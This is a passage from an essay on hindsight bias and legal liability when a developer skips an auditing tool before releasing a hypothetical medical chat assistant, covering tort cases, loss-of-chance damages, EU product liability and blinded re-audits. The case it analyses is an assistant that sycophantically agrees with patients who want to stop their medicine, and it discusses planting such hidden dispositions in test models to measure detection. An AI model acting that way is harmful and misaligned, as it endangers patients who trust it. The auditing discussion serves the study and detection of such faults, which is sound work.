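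Levy notes that some philosophers think negligence is blameworthy only when a person knowingly risked being ignorant. This view might excuse engineers who had never heard of the auditing tool. The engineers at Alder, Birch and Cedar would be harder to excuse, because they knew the tool existed and chose to go without the information it might have provided.

### What people say when they see both outcomes

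Philosophers often assume that most people blame the unlucky more than the lucky. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested this assumption with a story about a toymaker who switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the problems are over and does not have the paint tested. In one ending the paint contains lead and three children die, and in the other it contains none.

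When 254 people each read only one ending, those who read about the deaths judged the toymaker more harshly. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% of them blamed him more than the average reader of the harmless ending did, and about 86% wanted to punish him more. They also thought the paint had been more likely to contain lead. Statistically, the differences in perceived probability and negligence could account for the effect on blame but only part of the effect on punishment.

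Another 320 people read both endings. Of these, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 89% thought their actions equally wrong, but only 55% would have punished them equally. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because most people do not have the intuition behind it. That seems too strong, since a majority can be mistaken about morality, and people who see two cases side by side may give matching answers partly to look consistent. But the results suggest that much of the extra blame in ordinary judgments comes from a higher estimate of the risk, not from a considered belief that outcomes should count.

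Results for blame are less clear in other studies. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń asked people about a farmer who spends her flood protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. The outcome changed blame by 0.70 standard deviations when people read one ending and by 0.49 when they read both. The difference in people's estimates of the probability of a flood almost vanished when they read both. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence that the higher estimates are a bias, but they are more tentative about blame. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports that the effect on blame fell by half when people could compare outcomes.

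*Mental states*, a recent review (Kupfer et al., 2026), instead groups blame with punishment as judgments that depend heavily on outcomes, and contrasts both with judgments of wrongness. Wording may explain some of the disagreement. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that Cushman's experiments, the best known on the other side, asked about "blame", whereas their own asked how "blameworthy" a person was.

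Blame also depends on how much people know about the decision. *They should have known better* varied a driver's negligence and the severity of the accident separately, in two studies of about 340 people each. It found that people who are told nothing about negligence often assume it, and concluded that earlier research had often overestimated the effect of outcomes. If readers learn from a news report only that a company left out a tool and patients went to hospital, they will probably assume the company was careless.

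None of these experiments included a company like Cedar. A lead test would presumably have found the lead, so participants never judged someone whose skipped test would have missed the problem. An experiment by Cushman that Levy describes comes closest. People blamed someone who had intended a harm less when something unrelated to that person caused it than when no harm occurred. If the same happened here, people would blame Cedar less than Alder, which is hard to justify on either moral view. But Cedar's own assistant gave the dangerous advice, so people might not see the harm as unrelated to Cedar.

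### Radios on tugboats

Companies blamed for not using a detection tool often argue that hardly anyone in their industry uses it. The leading American case rejecting this defence is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater at about midnight, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast.

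The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no radio receivers. With receivers, they could have heard warnings in time to take shelter. The Second Circuit agreed, in an opinion that Learned Hand wrote fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. Hand reasoned that courts, not the industry, must decide what care requires, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, even though common practice is usually prudent.

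Hand's remarks on custom went further than the case needed because, as he noted, some tugs carried receivers and some did not, so there was no settled practice to overrule. A receiver was also cheap and reasonably reliable. The case therefore rules out "nobody else does it" as a complete defence, but it does not require companies to buy unproven devices. Similarly, some AI developers run auditing tools and others don't.

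The *Hooper* judgment's approach to causation could also matter for ignored alarms. The trial judge found that the warnings *should* have caused the tugs to seek shelter. He seems to have asked what careful masters would have done, so the tugs' owner could not avoid liability by arguing that these particular masters might have sailed on. The same reasoning would support using the medication company's 32% figure, which assumes that its engineers act on every alarm.

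The barges also leaked badly, and their pumps failed. This did not excuse the tugs' owner, but it halved what the owner owed for the lost barges. If another firm had built the medication assistant into its own app without checking it, a court might similarly divide the loss between the two companies.

Courts might not fully apply the *Hooper* rule to AI developers. Choi explains that American courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, because experts disagree about best practice and judges are reluctant to choose between them. He suggests that this standard may suit AI developers better while their methods are still changing quickly. It would protect a developer who skipped a tool that few others used, but count against one who skipped a tool that had become routine. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung,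 2024), courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence even under the ordinary standard.

### An eye test for one patient in 25,000

Courts have occasionally overruled custom even in medicine. The most disputed example is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 for short-sightedness. From 1963 she came back many times, mostly about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure usually damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

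Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine eye-pressure tests for patients under 40. Glaucoma affected 2–3% of people over that age but only about 1 in 25,000 of those under it. A jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Washington reversed the verdict and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a jury to decide only how much they should pay. The court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, that it would certainly have revealed the disease, and that early treatment could have stopped the damage. It cited *The T. J. Hooper* to explain why following custom did not protect the doctors.

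One criticism is that the court never worked out what its rule would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $10 and wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients, each of whom then needs another $100 of tests. Testing 25,000 people once would cost about $300,000, including the follow-up of 500 false alarms. But one test is not enough, because the disease can start later. The judges were told that permanent damage usually takes 5 to 10 years of raised pressure, so a doctor might repeat the test every five years. Four rounds between the ages of 20 and 40 would cost about $1.2m. Many people would think this a fair price for saving someone's sight, so the result may have been right, but the court had no basis for knowing whether it was.

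The majority's language also looks like hindsight. It conceded that a risk of 1 in 25,000 may seem tiny, but said that Helling, as that one person, was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. In 1963 nobody could have known that she was that person. A rule that protects her has to cover every patient with the same apparent risk, and the doctors could reasonably weigh the cost of testing them all.

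Justice Utter agreed with the result but not with calling it negligence. He wrote that the doctors had taken all the precautions their profession prescribed, and that the ruling attached a stigma of moral blame to them. He preferred to say that an innocent patient should not bear the loss when a doctor acted reasonably but could have prevented the harm with a simple test. This is strict liability, which requires someone to pay even though they were not at fault. It can appeal to anyone who accepts the control principle, because the injured person is compensated without anyone having to pretend that the doctor chose badly.

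Utter called the test's results "definitive", but he added that high pressure requires further tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. The test therefore raised false alarms, and the majority was too quick to say that it involved no judgment. The medication company's auditing tool is much less definitive, so *Helling* does little to support a claim that the engineers had to run it.

Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that seemed meant to restore the professional standard, but four years later the state's highest court held that the *Helling* rule still applied. According to LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief*, that decision means a doctor may be negligent for omitting a simple, risk-free test if the circumstances show that it is needed. Elisabeth Gates's severe short-sightedness raised her risk of glaucoma, which gave her doctors a particular reason to investigate.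 Under this more modest rule, an AI developer would have a harder time defending a skipped audit if its testers had already noticed something unusual.

### What a 16% chance is worth in court

Even if a user of the medication assistant proves that the company should have run the tool, the usual rule on causation still requires her to show that running it would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If the chance of that is 16%, she recovers nothing, but if it were 51%, she would recover everything. Choi expects hard questions about causation when a developer argues that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury.

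The usual rule has an odd effect when the same situation occurs many times. If 50 companies carelessly skip this tool and each injures one user, the tool would have prevented about 8 of the 50 injuries. Nobody can tell which 8, so all 50 claims fail. A company that skips only weak tools never pays damages, no matter how many times it skips them. If the chance of prevention is 51%, all 50 claims succeed, although the tool would have prevented only about half of the injuries.

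The loss-of-chance doctrine avoids this by treating a lost chance of a better outcome as an injury in itself. Washington's highest court considered it in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983). Leslie Herskovits had lung cancer, and his medical provider was late to diagnose it. The delay reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and he died. He would probably have died within five years even with a prompt diagnosis, so the trial court dismissed the claim. The higher court allowed the claim to proceed. Four of its nine judges reasoned that the reduced chance was itself the injury and that damages should be proportionate to it, and the court later adopted their approach.

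For Herskovits, this would mean damages of 14% of the full loss. Under the same approach, a user of the medication assistant who suffered $2m of harm would receive $320,000 for her 16% chance. Payments to all 50 injured users would add up to the full losses of eight users, the number the tool would have saved.

These two percentages measure slightly different things. Out of 100 patients like Herskovits, 25 would survive despite the delay, 14 would die because of it, and 61 would die anyway. The delay therefore accounts for 14 of the 75 deaths, or about 19%. The 16% in the medication case corresponds to the 19%, not the 14%, because it applies only to assistants that would have caused harm without the tool. A court that borrowed the doctrine would need to be clear about which kind of percentage an expert was giving.

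Under the usual rule, hindsight bias matters only if it pushes the estimate over 50%, but then the user receives full damages instead of nothing. If an investigator's estimate of the chance of prevention were 90%, she would receive the full $2m under the usual rule and $1.8m under loss of chance, which is still far too much. When a small error crosses the 50% line, loss of chance limits the overpayment. If the true figure were 45% and a jury put it at 55%, she would be overpaid by $2m under the usual rule and by only $200,000 under loss of chance. But loss of chance also magnifies errors that make no difference under the usual rule, and an exaggeration from 16% to 36% would more than double the payment.

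A user must still prove a breach, so the doctrine would not help her if leaving out the tool was reasonable. Some American states reject the doctrine, and the House of Lords refused to apply it to a delayed cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). American courts that accept it have mostly confined it to medical malpractice, where patients pay for the best available chance and doctors often have good survival statistics. Users of a medical chat assistant could argue that they relied on it much as patients rely on doctors, but a 16% estimate based on auditing games would be far less reliable than a survival rate for lung cancer.

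Many victims would never get to argue about percentages. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. They also note that several firms may share responsibility for a model's behaviour, which makes it harder to trace a harm to one developer's decision.

### When the claim is about the product

A user in the European Union may not have to show that the tool would have worked. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the company was careless or that an audit would have found the defect, so her claim does not depend on the 16% figure.

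The company can raise a state-of-knowledge defence. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product entered the market or service, or while the company still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at that time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or on its competitors' usual practices.

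The directive sets no minimum detection rate. It is hard to claim that a defect "could not be discovered" if an existing tool would have revealed it to 40% of the engineers who used it. A tool too unreliable to support a negligence claim might therefore still defeat the defence. But hindsight can bias this judgment too, so a court should ask whether people who had not read the hospital reports could have used the tools available at the time to find the fault.

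The directive also allows member states to keep existing rules that deny companies this defence, and to introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they are proportionate and justified by the public interest. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. The same company might therefore have a defence in one country but not in another, which further shows that liability under these rules is not a measure of blame.

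### Whether a company can have a duty to use a weak tool

Developers sometimes argue that they can't have a duty to run a tool that doesn't work reliably, but the Hand formula already allows for unreliability, which reduces a precaution's value. The tugs in *The T. J. Hooper* needed radios to hear weather forecasts, even though forecasts are often wrong. The developers' argument does have some support from Choi's point that nobody expects a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research, and from the emphasis in *Helling* on a test with certain results.

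A hypothetical tool finds only 5% of dangerous dispositions, costs $20,000 to run, and wrongly flags 1 sound model in 200. As before, the risk is 5%, the loss is $100m, an investigation costs $2m, and the remedy works 80% of the time. If the engineers investigate every alarm, the tool prevents an average of $0.2m in losses, at an expected cost of about $35,000 including investigations. Leaving it out would be careless, even though it misses 19 out of 20 dangerous dispositions.

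If the same tool flagged 20% of sound models, the expected cost of running it and investigating its alarms would rise to about $0.4m, twice what it saves. The engineers would do better to ignore its alarms, and then there would be no point in running it. The tool is worth running only if it flags fewer than about 9% of sound models. So developers can have a duty to use a weak tool that is cheap, but a low price alone does not create that duty. Critics who mention only the price and the detection rate leave out the false alarm rate, which determines whether the tool in this example is worth using.

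Developers often don't know an auditing tool's false alarm rate, because researchers seldom publish it. This gives them some excuse at first, but a company could try a cheap tool on a few earlier models that have caused no known trouble and count the alarms. If it never does this, it has little basis for claiming later that the false alarms would have been unmanageable.

Even where the duty is clear, a damages claim may be a poor way to enforce it. The 5% tool has only a 4% chance of preventing the harm, so a user would recover nothing under the usual rule and 4% of her loss where a court accepted loss of chance. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that regulation should be the main way to govern advanced AI, partly because a regulator can penalise a company for ignoring a safety requirement before anyone is hurt. A regulator could fine Alder, Birch and Cedar equally for skipping a required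 audit, provided that it also inspects companies whose products have harmed nobody.

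## Ways to make a review after harm more accurate

Psychologists have tested two main ways to help people judge a decision after its outcome is known. One has them work through other ways events could have turned out, and the other withholds the outcome until they have judged the decision.

### Writing down other outcomes

Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists the history of a patient with three possible diagnoses. One group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Three other groups first learned that a particular diagnosis was correct. Some people in every group also had to write down one piece of evidence from the history for each of the three diagnoses. Peters reports that among these people, knowing the answer no longer made a statistically significant difference to their estimates. Roese and Vohs say that the exercise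 reduced the bias but did not completely remove it. Their description is safer, because a real difference can fail to reach significance in a small group.

Lowe and Reckers tried something similar with the Phoenix jurors who rated a bankrupt company's auditors. Some of the jurors who knew about the bankruptcy also had to consider outcomes in which the company stayed solvent, estimate how likely these had been, and add an outcome of their own. The exercise raised their average rating from 2.97 to 4.21, which closed almost two thirds of the gap between jurors who knew about the bankruptcy and jurors who didn't.

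According to Roese and Vohs, imagining a different outcome tends to weaken hindsight bias, but imagining a different action that would have prevented the outcome can strengthen it, because it supplies a satisfying explanation. Thinking "if only the engineers had run the tool" can therefore make the bias worse. An assessor of the medication assistant should instead write down how the same release might have ended harmlessly, or how the engineers might have run the tool and still missed the problem, for example by spending the whole audit on a suspicious feature about drug prices.

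Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternative outcomes, because people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Peters describes an experiment by Nario and Branscombe in which explaining one alternative removed the bias, but explaining several pushed people's estimates below those of people who had never heard the outcome. An assessor who overcorrects may excuse a careless company, and she can't tell from her own answer that she has overcorrected.

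Courts would find the exercise hard to use. A judge can ask jurors to imagine other outcomes but does not normally make them write any down. The judge in the flood study asked jurors to do this, without success. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, thinks the methods that partly work are too foreign to legal procedure to be practical. Peters is more hopeful, and suggests that if jurors could take notes, the defence could ask them to list the evidence for each side's account.

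He also points to Stallard and Worthington's mock trial, in which a defence lawyer told jurors that the plaintiff wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and urged them not to second-guess the defendants. The share of jurors who found negligence fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 29% among people who did not know the outcome. But a good closing speech might have lowered that 29% as well, so part of the fall may have been ordinary persuasion.

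Regulators and company investigators have more freedom than courts, and can require everyone on a review to write down alternatives. But once a harm is public, they may have spent weeks building a single account of it before they start. After a scandal, nearly all reviewers also know what the public thinks and wants to hear. Peters cites research by Tetlock showing that people weigh both sides more carefully when they must justify a decision to someone whose views they don't know. When they know those views, they tend to shift towards them.

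### Judging the decision before hearing the outcome

In a split trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Peters cites a 1963 study by Zeisel and Callahan, in which verdicts for the defence rose from 34% to 56% when courts split trials. Courts may have chosen to split weaker cases, but plaintiffs also won less often in split trials in a simulation by Horowitz and Bordens, at 62.5% compared with 87.5% in ordinary trials. Plaintiffs who won split trials did receive more money.

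These studies show that splitting a trial helps defendants. To learn whether it makes verdicts more accurate, researchers also need a group who judge before any harm occurs. Matt Groebe describes an experiment with such a group in The Jury Expert, based on a version of the case about the unattended drawbridge. Of the students who considered the question before any flood, 41% wanted to require a bridge operator. Of those who read an ordinary trial transcript with full details of the damage, 95% held the city liable for not having one. In the split trial, where students knew about the flood but not how much damage it had done, 54% held the city liable.

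Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since a real difference of 13 points could easily fail to reach significance in a small experiment. His students' estimates of the flood's probability also did not differ significantly between the three groups. If the groups thought the flood equally likely but judged the city differently, the split trial may have reduced outcome bias more than hindsight bias.

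A second experiment suggests that jurors guess at information the court withholds. Before reading the split-trial transcript, some participants read about a minor flood and wrote down the most likely damage to the plaintiff's shop. Others read about the disastrous floods in Nashville and wrote down the most severe damage. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second.

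News reports would have a similar effect on jurors in a well-known AI case, who would not need to imagine the damage. The court also can't completely hide the size of the harm, because the Hand formula requires an estimate of the loss. It could tell jurors what range of injuries the engineers should have expected, and disclose the actual injuries later.

Peters describes a more ambitious proposal by Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, under which jurors would not learn which option the defendant chose until they had decided which one it should have chosen. This works only if either choice could have led to the lawsuit. Their example is a food plant that must decide whether to treat its waste with a chemical that prevents infections but may cause cancer. An unused detection tool rarely meets this condition, because patients seldom sue over a delayed chat assistant, so jurors would guess that the company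 had skipped the tool.

A regulator could better disguise the case by collecting the files of ten releases, cutting each off at the date of the decision, removing the names, and asking a panel to rate all ten decisions without saying that one of them ended in harm. If the panel rated the medication company's decision no worse than the others, a harsher verdict from people who know the outcome would need some other justification. The regulator would have to choose the documents by the same rule for every release. Otherwise someone who knew about the hospital admissions might include every message in which the medication company's staff raised concerns, but only the formal reports from the other companies. Panel members may still recognise a famous case, so the regulator should ask them afterwards whether they did and exclude the ratings of those who say yes.

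### Running the audit again without the answer

Such a panel can judge the decision not to use the tool, but it can't determine what the tool would have found. To find out, someone has to repeat the audit with people who don't know the answer, as radiologists do when they re-read old scans.

For the medication assistant, the reviewer would first recover the detection tool as it was on the day the company decided not to use it, including its instructions and any AI model that helped interpret its results. If the tool's makers have since taught it to look for bad medical advice, perhaps because of this case, the new version reveals little about the old one. The reviewer also needs the assistant as it was that day. If the company trained the assistant further before release, the reviewer should test the released version too, since that version did the harm.

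The auditors should have roughly the skill, time and budget that the company's engineers would have had. They can know what the engineers knew, that the system is a medical assistant and has passed its ordinary tests, but nothing about the hospital admissions. Each team works alone, because teams that share ideas will tend to succeed or fail together.

Every team also receives control models in random order and isn't told how many there are. Some have no known disposition and are used to measure the false alarm rate. Others have a different disposition, so that a team can't assume every faulty model has the same fault. Control models also help expose leaks. If several teams report dangerous advice about quitting medicines in models that never give it, they have probably heard about the case.

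Before the teams start, the reviewer must write down what will count as a detection and how many guesses each team may make. Suppose 5 of 12 teams report that the assistant agrees with users who want to stop their medicine, which gives a blind detection rate of 42%. If three more teams report only that the assistant is "too agreeable", counting them would raise the rate to 67%. Someone who knows about the harm would be tempted to count them, because the vague phrase now looks like a warning. The reviewer can reasonably decide to count such reports, but only before the teams start, and should then allow for the chance that a vague warning would have led to the wrong repair.

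Because only 12 teams were tested, the 42% success rate (5 out of 12) is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 15% to 72%. If the engineers act on half of the alarms and their remedy works 80% of the time, the chance of prevention is about 17%, with a range from 6% to 29%. Even a rough estimate can therefore settle a legal question, since this whole range is below the 50% that a claimant needs.

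If the court assumes instead that careful engineers would have acted on every alarm, the estimate rises to 33% and the range runs from 12% to 58%, so the court can no longer decide the claim from this result. With 20 detections among 48 teams, the detection rate would still be 42%, but its interval would shrink to about 28% to 57%. The chance of prevention would then lie between about 22% and 45%, and the claim would fail again. These ranges treat the other probabilities as known, so the real uncertainty is greater.

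The reviewer also needs to estimate the false alarm rate in the same way. If each of the 12 teams examined one model with no known fault and 3 of them raised an alarm, the false alarm rate would be 25%, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. Using the central estimates, an alarm would have raised the engineers' estimate of the probability of a dangerous disposition from 5% to only about 8%. The reviewer can narrow the interval with little extra effort by giving each team more models with no known fault.

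The reviewer must separately estimate whether staff would have acted on an alarm. The reviewer could show engineers who don't know the case a mixture of genuine and false alarms, along with a release date and the consequences of missing it, and count how often they delay the release. People may take more care in a study than in ordinary work, so records of how the company handled earlier alarms are better evidence where they exist. To test whether a repair would have prevented the harm, the reviewer could give another team only the wording of the alarm and ask them to repair a copy of the assistant. The reviewer would then try the harmful conversations on the repaired copy.

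All this requires auditors who have not heard the news. If there are none, the reviewer can plant similar dispositions in other models. One model might agree with patients who want to cancel a follow-up scan, and another with drivers who want to ignore a warning light. Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how a model had acquired its disposition, so the reviewer should plant these through feedback on answers, as happened with the medication assistant, rather than through documents that describe them. The result will be a detection rate for faults of this general kind, and the rate for the assistant's own fault may be higher or lower. Using several models would show how much the rate varies.

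A language model might also serve as a blind auditor, even after every human expert has heard about the incident. If its training ended before the incident, its training data can't include any account of it, and the reviewer could cut off its internet access. This is an inference from how such models are trained, not an established method. Repeating the audit hundreds of times would give a precise rate for that one auditor, but the auditor might perform much better or worse than the company's engineers. Someone would also have to preserve the old model, since companies withdraw and replace their models.

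A blinded re-audit is mainly evidence about causation, because the engineers could not have known its result when they made their decision.

### Legal rules that limit hindsight

Rachlinski divides courts' methods into those that exclude information nobody could have had before the harm and those that apply a standard that existed before it.

The main example of excluding evidence is the American rule on later repairs, under which a plaintiff generally can't prove negligence by showing that the defendant made something safer after the accident. The medication company can therefore retrain its assistant and start running the auditing tool without giving the plaintiff evidence of negligence. The rule also avoids giving companies a reason to delay repairs.

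*Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* (Eberwine, 2005) examines one of that rule's exceptions. If the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use a later repair to show that it was. So if a company claims that no tool could have found the fault, the jury may hear that the company now uses one. The jury would still have to consider whether the tool worked as well at the time of the decision.

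The rule also may not exclude the investigation itself, because many federal courts treat an investigation after an accident as different from a repair. A jury might therefore hear about the investigator's successful search even if it could not hear that the company later bought the tool. The search is probably more misleading than the purchase, because it makes detection look easy. A judge who admits evidence of the search could at least let the jury hear how often blind auditors found the same fault.

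Rachlinski notes that the rule excluding evidence of later repairs gives the jury slightly less information, and that it may be an overreaction if hindsight bias is small. He also observes that courts guard against the bias mostly where juries decide the facts, and suggests that judges recognise it more easily in others than in themselves. A regulator that both writes the procedure and judges the company may overlook its own hindsight bias for the same reason.

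Industry custom is the most familiar standard that exists before a harm occurs. Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, wanted courts to give custom more weight so that jurors would have less need to estimate how likely the harm had looked beforehand. But he accepted that custom can be a poor guide to reasonable care when the people at risk know less than the industry or can't easily bargain with it. Users of chat assistants fit that description, since few of them know which audits a developer ran.

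Another danger is that if courts protected developers who ran an approved list of auditing tools, developers might run only those tools, even after better ones appeared. The law of trusts provides an example. From the eighteenth century, English courts kept a list of safe investments, which at first contained only government bonds. A trustee who bought from the list was not liable if the investment lost money, while one who bought anything else had to cover the loss. Trustees therefore kept to a few cautious investments with low returns. A list of auditing tools would need frequent revision, because auditing methods change much faster than government bonds.

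Certification is a more flexible version of the same idea, in which an outside body checks a developer's practices before any harm occurs. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose that a US federal body certify AI developers. They expect the industry to resist compulsory certification, so they suggest rewarding certified developers with a limit on liability. They model this limit on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They acknowledge that such a cap does not limit the danger itself. It also doesn't make verdicts more accurate, because it limits what the company pays whether the verdict is correct or mistaken.

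A model's certificate could count as evidence that its developer took reasonable care. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have gone further by giving developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Legislators have since amended the bill, and the protection a certificate gives, if any, depends on the final wording. A full defence would greatly reduce the effect of hindsight bias, but the outcome of a case would then depend almost entirely on how well the certifier had done its work.

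### Records made before the harm

An assessor can avoid much of the guesswork if the engineers recorded their reasons before the release. The record might include their estimates of the risk and the loss, the detection tool's error rates in their own trials, and the calculation that led them to leave it out. The assessor can then check each figure against what was known at the time. Without such a record, she has to reconstruct the figures after learning of the harm, and the engineers have to rely on memories that the same knowledge may have changed.

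The record should also list what would change the decision, such as a cheaper version of the tool or a complaint from a tester. If one of these occurred before the release and nobody reconsidered the decision, the assessor has found a failure that can be identified without hindsight.

Some developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This can help an assessor because it records which dangers the developer considered and why the developer thought the remaining risk was acceptable. If the medication company's safety case relied on the ordinary tests to rule out dangerous advice, she can ask whether anyone had checked that those tests included patients who wanted to quit their medicine. But she should ask the same question about safety cases for assistants that did no harm, since every safety case will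 have gaps that look obvious once something has gone wrong.

Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety practices throughout development, not only at release, and to disclose them to an independent auditor. One of their models is aviation, where software standards require documentation through the whole life of a program. The auditor could also keep dated copies, so that a company could not improve its stated reasons after a harm without being noticed.

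A careless developer could use these measures to escape blame. It could hire somebody to write plausible reasons for skipping every expensive tool, obtain a certificate, and then tell the court that any criticism is hindsight. As a warning, Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where formal procedures existed but people strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge", which contributed to the Fukushima disaster. Rachlinski sees a similar danger in court, where judges might use hindsight bias as an excuse to dismiss claims by plaintiffs they already dislike.

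The objection is strong against rules that reward companies just for having paperwork, but weaker if the records contain figures that outsiders can test. A company that put the risk of serious harm at 5% for each of 40 releases should expect about two such harms. If there were eight, its estimates were far too low, even if each document looked careful. An auditor could also repeat the company's tool trials on a few models the auditor chooses. Records can also count against a careless company, for instance if the only recorded reason for skipping a cheap test is a launch deadline.

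Legal protection should also have limits. Kierans and colleagues report that courts judging nuclear operators consider not only whether they complied with regulations but also how they responded to known threats and whether they carried out auditors' recommendations. Under that approach, a certificate might help the medication company defend its decision to skip an unreliable tool, but it would not excuse engineers who had seen the assistant tell a patient to stop taking a drug and released it anyway. Hindsight most distorts judgments about decisions like skipping the tool, whereas the engineers already knew about the failure when they released the assistant.

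Lawyers may advise engineers to write nothing down, because candid notes about a tool's weaknesses or a tester's doubts could become the plaintiff's best evidence. A legislature could change that incentive by limiting any legal protection to companies that gave their records to an outsider before the release. A company that kept no records would then have to defend its decision without that protection, before people who already knew how the release had turned out.
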